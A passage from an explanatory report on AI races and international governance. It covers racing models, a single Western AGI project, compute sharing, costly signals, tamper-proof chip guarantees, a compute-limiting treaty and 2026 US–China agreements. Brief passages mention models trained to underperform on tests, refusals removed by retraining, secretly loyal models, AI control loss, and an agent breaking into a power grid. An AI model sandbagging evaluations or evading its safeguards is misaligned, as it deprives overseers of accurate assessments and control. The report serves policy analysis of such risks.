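Wider access could also create more developers, each tempted to neglect safety in order to win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a mathematical model with the following assumptions:

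- There are n teams. Each has a capability that chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins the race.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does. The number e stands for enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.
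- Each team makes its best choice given what the others do.

A high μ means that skill decides the race, and a low μ means that cutting corners does.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. The cost is ε times the chance that it would have won anyway, which is 1 ÷ n. The gain and the cost balance when

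s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ at 2 and e at 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. A team with four competitors will probably lose anyway, so it has less to fear from making its own AI riskier.

The table shows the chance of disaster from the model's formulas when e is 1.

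| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 8 | 5 teams, μ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams to a race to build advanced AI usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four competitors than against one.

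Knowing how capable the teams are also tends to increase the danger. When every team's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to complete safety. If it is barely ahead, it takes hardly any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race was always at least as safe when no team knew any team's capability, including its own, as when teams knew their own or everyone's. But when e and μ, the importance of capability relative to safety, are both low, public knowledge is safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

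Debs and Monteiro found that secrecy can cause preventive wars. That appears to conflict with this result, but the two models deal with different dangers, and a government has to worry about both. News that a rival is only weeks behind could make a laboratory skip its safety tests, while secrecy could make the rival's government fear the worst.

Teams can avoid some of the conflict by revealing their precautions but not their progress. In a 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom judged that openness about safety methods and goals would probably be good. He was more doubtful about openly sharing source code, scientific results and capabilities. Sharing these makes a monopoly on AI less likely, but it also shrinks the leader's lead. If a laboratory's lead shrinks from a year to a month, it can no longer spend six months on safety and still finish first.

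The racing model also suggests a way to share AI without adding competitors. If the losers know they will be able to use the winner's AI, they have less to lose, which lowers e. With five teams, μ at 2 and everyone's capability public, halving e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 45%, close to the 42% for two teams with e still at 1. Sharing the benefits of AI with other countries may therefore reduce the danger without increasing n, which would rise if they were given the means to build it.

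The model leaves out regulators, agreements between teams and any chance to correct mistakes. It also treats the winner's power over everyone else as a problem only for the losing teams, and omits people outside the race, who may have the most to fear from a single winner.

### One Western AGI project or several?

The most direct way to have fewer competitors would be to merge the leading American and allied companies' efforts into one AGI project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how this would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

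A merger would end most of the racing between Western companies, though teams within the merged project might still compete. Regulation could slow the race without a merger. Competition also sometimes improves safety, since companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips in a single project could speed up Western research, and a larger lead would give the United States more time to pause before building superintelligence. But bureaucracy might slow the project, and China might respond with a merger of its own or a blockade of Taiwan. American leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

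A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, but it would also be a more attractive target. Forethought expects better security to help more against small groups than against China, which has the skill to keep trying and would want the model weights even more.

The largest drawback of a single Western AI project would be that it concentrates power. Fewer independent experts would be able to expose models that were secretly loyal to a person or group, and no Western competitor would push the project to sell its best services to the public. The project would also probably work closely with the president. Lawmakers could impose checks and balances, but Forethought asks what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring them.

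Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It puts the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers do, and a reader with a higher estimate could use the same analysis to reach the opposite conclusion. If five independent projects each had a 10% chance of losing control of their AI, the chance of at least one such failure would be 41%. The figure would be lower if the projects all made the same mistakes or learned from one another, but a single project would still be safer in this respect.

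The design of the projects may matter more than their number. A single project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then let private companies adapt its models and sell access to them. If there were several projects, a rule could require the leader to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) of its best model. If the effective compute of the best model grew tenfold a year, competitors could always buy a model about a year behind it.

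Governments could also share control of advanced AI. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores the idea of several governments building AGI together. A partial precedent is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and ten other countries founded in 1964. The American member began with 61% of the votes, and its share fell as other countries used the satellites more. Sharing control of communications satellites was fairly easy, though, because no member could use them to conquer the others.

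### Sharing compute among democracies

The democratic coalition that Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose would spread compute more widely, but only among its members. It would be a loose network without a formal treaty. Members would speed up investment in one another's data centres and do joint safety research, and export rules could favour them when chips are scarce. The partners would contribute resources the United States is short of, such as Canadian hydroelectric power and Australian solar power.

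Hosting a data centre would give a country partial control over it. If Microsoft builds one in Kenya, the government could tax and inspect the site and would have something to bargain with, even though the operator, the chips and probably the models would still be foreign. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that even a single-digit share of the world's compute could give a country or bloc influence, if it could credibly threaten to switch its data centres off.

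Delay is the main practical obstacle to spreading computing power more widely. A typical large data centre takes an estimated 24 months to start operating in the United States and 42 in Germany, and each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt site an estimated $550 million over its life. One proposal is for governments to speed up permits and grid connections instead of paying subsidies. For now, companies have a strong commercial reason to keep building where most of the computing power already is.

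The coalition would reduce its members' dependence on the United States and make American control less complete. It would not reassure China, because its purpose is to keep democracies ahead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that democracies don't need a monopoly and that a clear lead would relieve the pressure to cut corners on safety. The racing model supports the second claim, since in it a leader with a wide lead takes more precautions. But the model takes enmity as given. A coalition that set out to keep China behind could increase enmity, and if enmity doubled, the leader would need twice the lead to be equally careful.

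### Each remedy can worsen the other danger

Restricting access to advanced AI to prevent misuse leaves it with fewer owners. Those owners may be able to dominate others, and their rivals have more to fear. Spreading access to reduce that fear gives more people the chance to misuse AI.

Wider access also makes any later agreement harder to check. If governments agreed to limit dangerous training, and each developer had a 2% chance per year of breaking the limit undetected, the chance of at least one hidden breach in a year would be about 10% with five developers and 64% with 50. Inspectors would find it hardest to monitor weights that anyone can copy to a private server. Limits on very large training runs would be easier to enforce, because those runs need data centres that satellites can find.

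Some forms of sharing involve less of this conflict. A developer that sells cheap access to its model can spread the benefits widely and still refuse to help build a biological weapon. But a rival government has little reason to trust this access, because the developer or its government can end it at any time. Weights and chips are more reassuring because the giver can't easily take them back, but that also makes them dangerous if they reach someone who would misuse them.

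Buterin's 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later* describes a way for many countries to share control over large AI chips, which would keep running only if several international bodies approved every week. The approval would apply to all such chips or none, so no government could switch off its rivals' chips and keep its own running. This could reassure a country that fears being shut out, and it would let the world pause the chips in an emergency. But somebody would have to build the mechanism and persuade everyone that there was no secret way to bypass it, and millions of chips without it are already in use.

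## Can the side in the lead reassure the others?

A country that leads in AI could also keep its lead while trying to convince its rivals that it won't use that lead to destroy them. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. They argue that it would serve American interests because even a war that America won would probably do the country extreme harm. At points in the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep the standoff stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

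Under their narrow definition of restraint, the United States would promise only not to threaten another country's survival. It could keep that promise and still demand better terms over trade or Taiwan. Restraint would therefore ease only the worst fears behind the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it.

### Four kinds of costly signal

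A government planning to dominate its rivals would also promise to leave them alone, so a promise by itself proves little. A costly signal is a sacrifice that a state with bad intentions would not make. Patell and Guest compare four kinds, which differ in when the state makes the sacrifice and whether it can avoid making it.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A president publicly vows to respect other countries' sovereignty and would lose credibility by going back on it |
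| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A country mobilises its troops in a crisis |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A country keeps paying for a base abroad to show that it will defend an ally |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | A country places chips abroad, where the host can seize them |

The troops and the base show that a country is willing to fight, but costs of those two kinds are much worse at showing that it is willing to hold back. Suppose a war now would leave the leading country worse off by 3, and dominating its rival later would be worth 10 to an aggressive government and nothing to a peaceful one. If a sunk cost would persuade the rival not to attack, a peaceful government would accept a cost of up to 3 to avoid the war. An aggressive government would accept up to 13, because it would also get to dominate its rival.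 The rival can't use a sunk cost to tell the two governments apart, because the aggressive one would accept any cost that the peaceful one would. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they penalize breaking the promise. In Patell and Guest's model, even an aggressive government keeps its word if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it, which is 10 in this example. The rival then doesn't need to know which kind of government it faces. With a penalty of only 4, an aggressive government would break its promise for a net gain of 6.

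The penalty for breaking a public promise is probably too small to reassure a rival. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments could punish the United States only if they still had some power over it.

### Why the promise weakens as the lead grows

A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. A deposit of a million H100-equivalents would be about 5% of all the AI compute that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, the same deposit would be under 1% of it two years later. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows. They also warn that an aggressive country with powerful AI might take its chips back by force, though the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack.

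Leaders also change. The United States elects a president every four years, and the next one may be more aggressive, or the current one may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. In the model, the rival holds off only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the harm it would suffer from war divided by the harm it would suffer from being dominated. If war would do the rival 2 units of harm and domination would do it 10, the rival attacks once it puts that chance above 20%.

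Laws could make a promise outlast the person who made it. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress require presidents to consult it before a first strike and tighten the rules on reporting covert operations. The wording would matter, because an AI-run attack might not meet existing definitions of conflict. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-run attack might disable a rival in a day without involving soldiers. New rules for secret AI weapons could also backfire by leading rivals to think that such weapons were close.

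### When partial reassurance is enough

A rival that doubts whether America could ever dominate it needs less reassurance than one that is sure America could. In an earlier example, a government put the total danger at 51% because it gave each of three steps an 80% chance. The last step was the United States using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten the government's survival. If the government counts war as a loss of 4 and domination as a loss of 10, it attacks when the danger exceeds 40%. If American signals lower its estimate for the last step to 60%, the total danger falls to 38% and the government waits, even though it still expects America to abuse a decisive advantage if it gets one.

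The promise also may not have to last forever, since a rival that expects to catch up in five years needs it to hold only that long. Regular diplomatic meetings could help during that time by giving the rival repeated evidence about whether American aims are changing.

This argument is persuasive under today's conditions, but it depends on the rival doubting that the United States would gain a decisive advantage. If an intelligence explosion removed that doubt, the danger would rise to 60%, and the same signals would no longer prevent an attack.

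### Guarantees that remove the option

Patell and Guest's other route is a foreclosure guarantee, which makes it impossible, or at least very difficult, for the leader to abuse its lead. For example, American AI systems might refuse to help attack another country even if the president ordered it. Developers already publish model specifications, which describe how their models should behave, and they could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to them.

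Nobody yet knows how to make such a refusal reliable. Users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with the weights can remove the refusal by retraining the model. A model that refused to design weapons might still make a discovery in physics that engineers could turn into a weapon. It might also help build a successor without the restriction. A rule that carried over to every later generation of models would solve that problem, but any mistake in it would be very hard to correct.

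A rival would also have to verify that every American system it knew about had the restriction, and that there were no secret systems without it. The second check is harder and would probably require tracking most of the country's large computing clusters.

Similar guarantees could apply to weapons. A missile could carry a lock that disables it when it enters a rival's airspace, leaving it useful only for defence elsewhere. This would reassure the rival only if most of the arsenal had such locks and neither side could fool them. Another possibility is an automatic penalty, like the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a member reported a serious violation, UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very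 unlikely to accept comparable limits on itself today.

### Chips that report on themselves

Many of these promises would be easier to believe if chips could prove how their owners were using them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this guarantee processor, which could check the data and sign statements about the chip's work with a secret key. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the key and could also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

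A signed reply can show roughly where a chip is. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. It could delay its reply to seem further away, but it could not seem closer unless someone extracted its key and used it to sign replies in Singapore.

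Chips could also enforce limits on training. Each guarantee processor would count its chip's operations, and the processors would combine their counts to certify that a model was trained with fewer operations than an agreed limit. Inspectors would learn nothing else about the model. The same hardware could block very large training runs that lack a valid licence.

A leader could also use these chips to share a model without giving away its weights. It would install the model on sealed chips in a rival's data centre, where the rival could use it privately but not copy it or remove its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues describe this access as irrevocable, which would address the rival's fear of being suddenly cut off. The access is irrevocable only if the leader also cannot withdraw the model through a later software update.

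None of this exists yet in a form that rival governments could rely on. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to enforce only simpler rules. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that development could take several years. The enclosure would have to resist a determined government with physical possession of the chip, and the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 do not have one. A developer could also undermine tests of what a model can do by training the model to perform badly on purpose.

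### Why a buyer may fear the same chips

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia and asked whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor", a hidden way for someone else to track or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, the idea behind the Chip Security Act. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and argued that adding them would give hackers a weakness to exploit. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of servers to catch smugglers.

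China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, but the fear is reasonable whatever Beijing's motive was. In Petrie and colleagues' design, a chip could stop working unless it installed a software update about every three months. The updates would keep the chip's security and rules current, but whoever issued them could shut down every chip within months by withholding them. If only the US government issued them, buyers would become more dependent on the United States.

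Petrie and colleagues would therefore publish the whole design and let all the governments involved monitor the supply chain. They would also keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Buyers would still have to confirm that their chips matched the published design, which they could do by cutting open a random sample. If 5% of a large shipment had been altered, and inspectors could always recognise an altered chip, a sample of 100 would miss the problem less than 1% of the time. If only 1% had been altered, the sample would miss it 37% of the time.

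### A treaty that limits computing power

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty that would stop anyone from gaining a decisive lead through superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, used an estimated 20 times the upper limit. Existing models could stay in use under the treaty, but developers could not train similar ones from scratch.

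Owners would have to move any cluster with the power of more than 16 H100s into a declared, monitored site. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the threshold for the ban. Colossus 2 could pass the ban threshold in half an hour, so inspectors at large sites would have to check what the chips were doing as well as count them.

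A secret site with 1,000 H100-equivalents is harder to rule out. It might need only about a megawatt of power, too little to stand out in satellite images, and it could reach the banned level of training compute in a month. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore track chips from the factory onwards and allow inspections of suspected sites. A run of 10²⁶ operations, closer to the scale of recent frontier models, would still take such a site about eight years, unless better algorithms reduced the compute required. The treaty would also ban research into such algorithms. That may be its hardest rule to enforce, because a few people can do some of this research on a small number of chips.

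Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, in extreme cases, with cyberattacks or military force against the hardware, including in countries that never joined. This carries the same dangers as using sabotage as a deterrent, though members would have agreed on the limit beforehand. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### Who would control the monitored sites?

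Moving chips into monitored sites would make them easier to inspect, but also easier to seize or bomb. If an American president expelled the inspectors, the United States could resume training with roughly seven times as much compute as China. A president could also use a complete list of large sites to find what to seize at home.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1946 and failed to agree on a solution. The American government proposed that an international authority take over the world's dangerous nuclear materials and plants. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviets wanted it to destroy them first. China could likewise object that, under an AI treaty, the United States would keep most of the chips while everyone waited to see whether the inspection system worked.

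Joint control could make up for some of this imbalance. Inspectors from several countries could work at every site, and some of the chips could move to neutral countries. Petrie and colleagues' hardware could go further by requiring several governments to approve each large training run, wherever the chips were. An American president who expelled the inspectors would still lack the other governments' approval, unless American engineers could get around the hardware.

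The voting rule would involve a trade-off between deadlock and the risk of being outvoted. Suppose five governments vote on each training run, and each has an independent 10% chance of voting no for political reasons. If all five must approve, the chance that the run is blocked is 41%. If three votes are enough, that chance falls below 1%, but three governments can then overrule the other two. Neither Washington nor Beijing would want to be outvoted, so each would probably insist on a veto and accept more deadlock.

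### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. None of their known agreements comes close to joint control of chips, and the two governments' written statements include only some of them.

| Meeting | What they reportedly agreed on AI | Where it comes from | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
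| May | Shared guardrails for advanced models | Press reports and Trump's remarks on Air Force One | What the guardrails are |
| September | A channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue | Written statements from both governments | Which incidents count |
| November | "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's interview with NBC | What "minimum" means |
| November | Human involvement in military decisions | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's interview with CNBC | Which decisions it covers |

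The May agreement was the vaguest. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed on shared guardrails, while The Next Web described Trump's comments as more procedural than substantive. The leaders also set up a trade board, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations, it appeared not to cover AI, advanced chips or export controls.

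The AI incident channel is the most solid result. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan just before the September summit, in talks that left out chip export controls. The White House then announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that China's one-page statement also mentioned the channel, the dialogue and plans to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises.

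Such a channel could be useful even between governments that don't trust each other. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by mistake, a quick warning could help Beijing recognise the break-in as an accident. But a government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, and the other side would have no immediate way to check.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

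Six days later, the United States tightened its chip controls with the rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. Trump and Xi met on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed at least minimum guardrails would be good but had not discussed how to define them. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

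The agreement on military decisions could matter most, but its wording is loose. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, but also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House recorded this in its written account of their meeting. The new promise is broader, but neither promise lets one side check whether the other is keeping it. Petrie and colleagues think chips inside weapons might one day certify how the software is set up, though an army could still replace those chips once a war began.

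These agreements are mostly cheap talk by Patell and Guest's standards, since neither country would face a set penalty for breaking them. They could still reduce misunderstandings and give officials a place to negotiate stronger measures. The chip rule may have made the agreements less reassuring to China. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

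The agreements also depend heavily on the two men who made them. Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).
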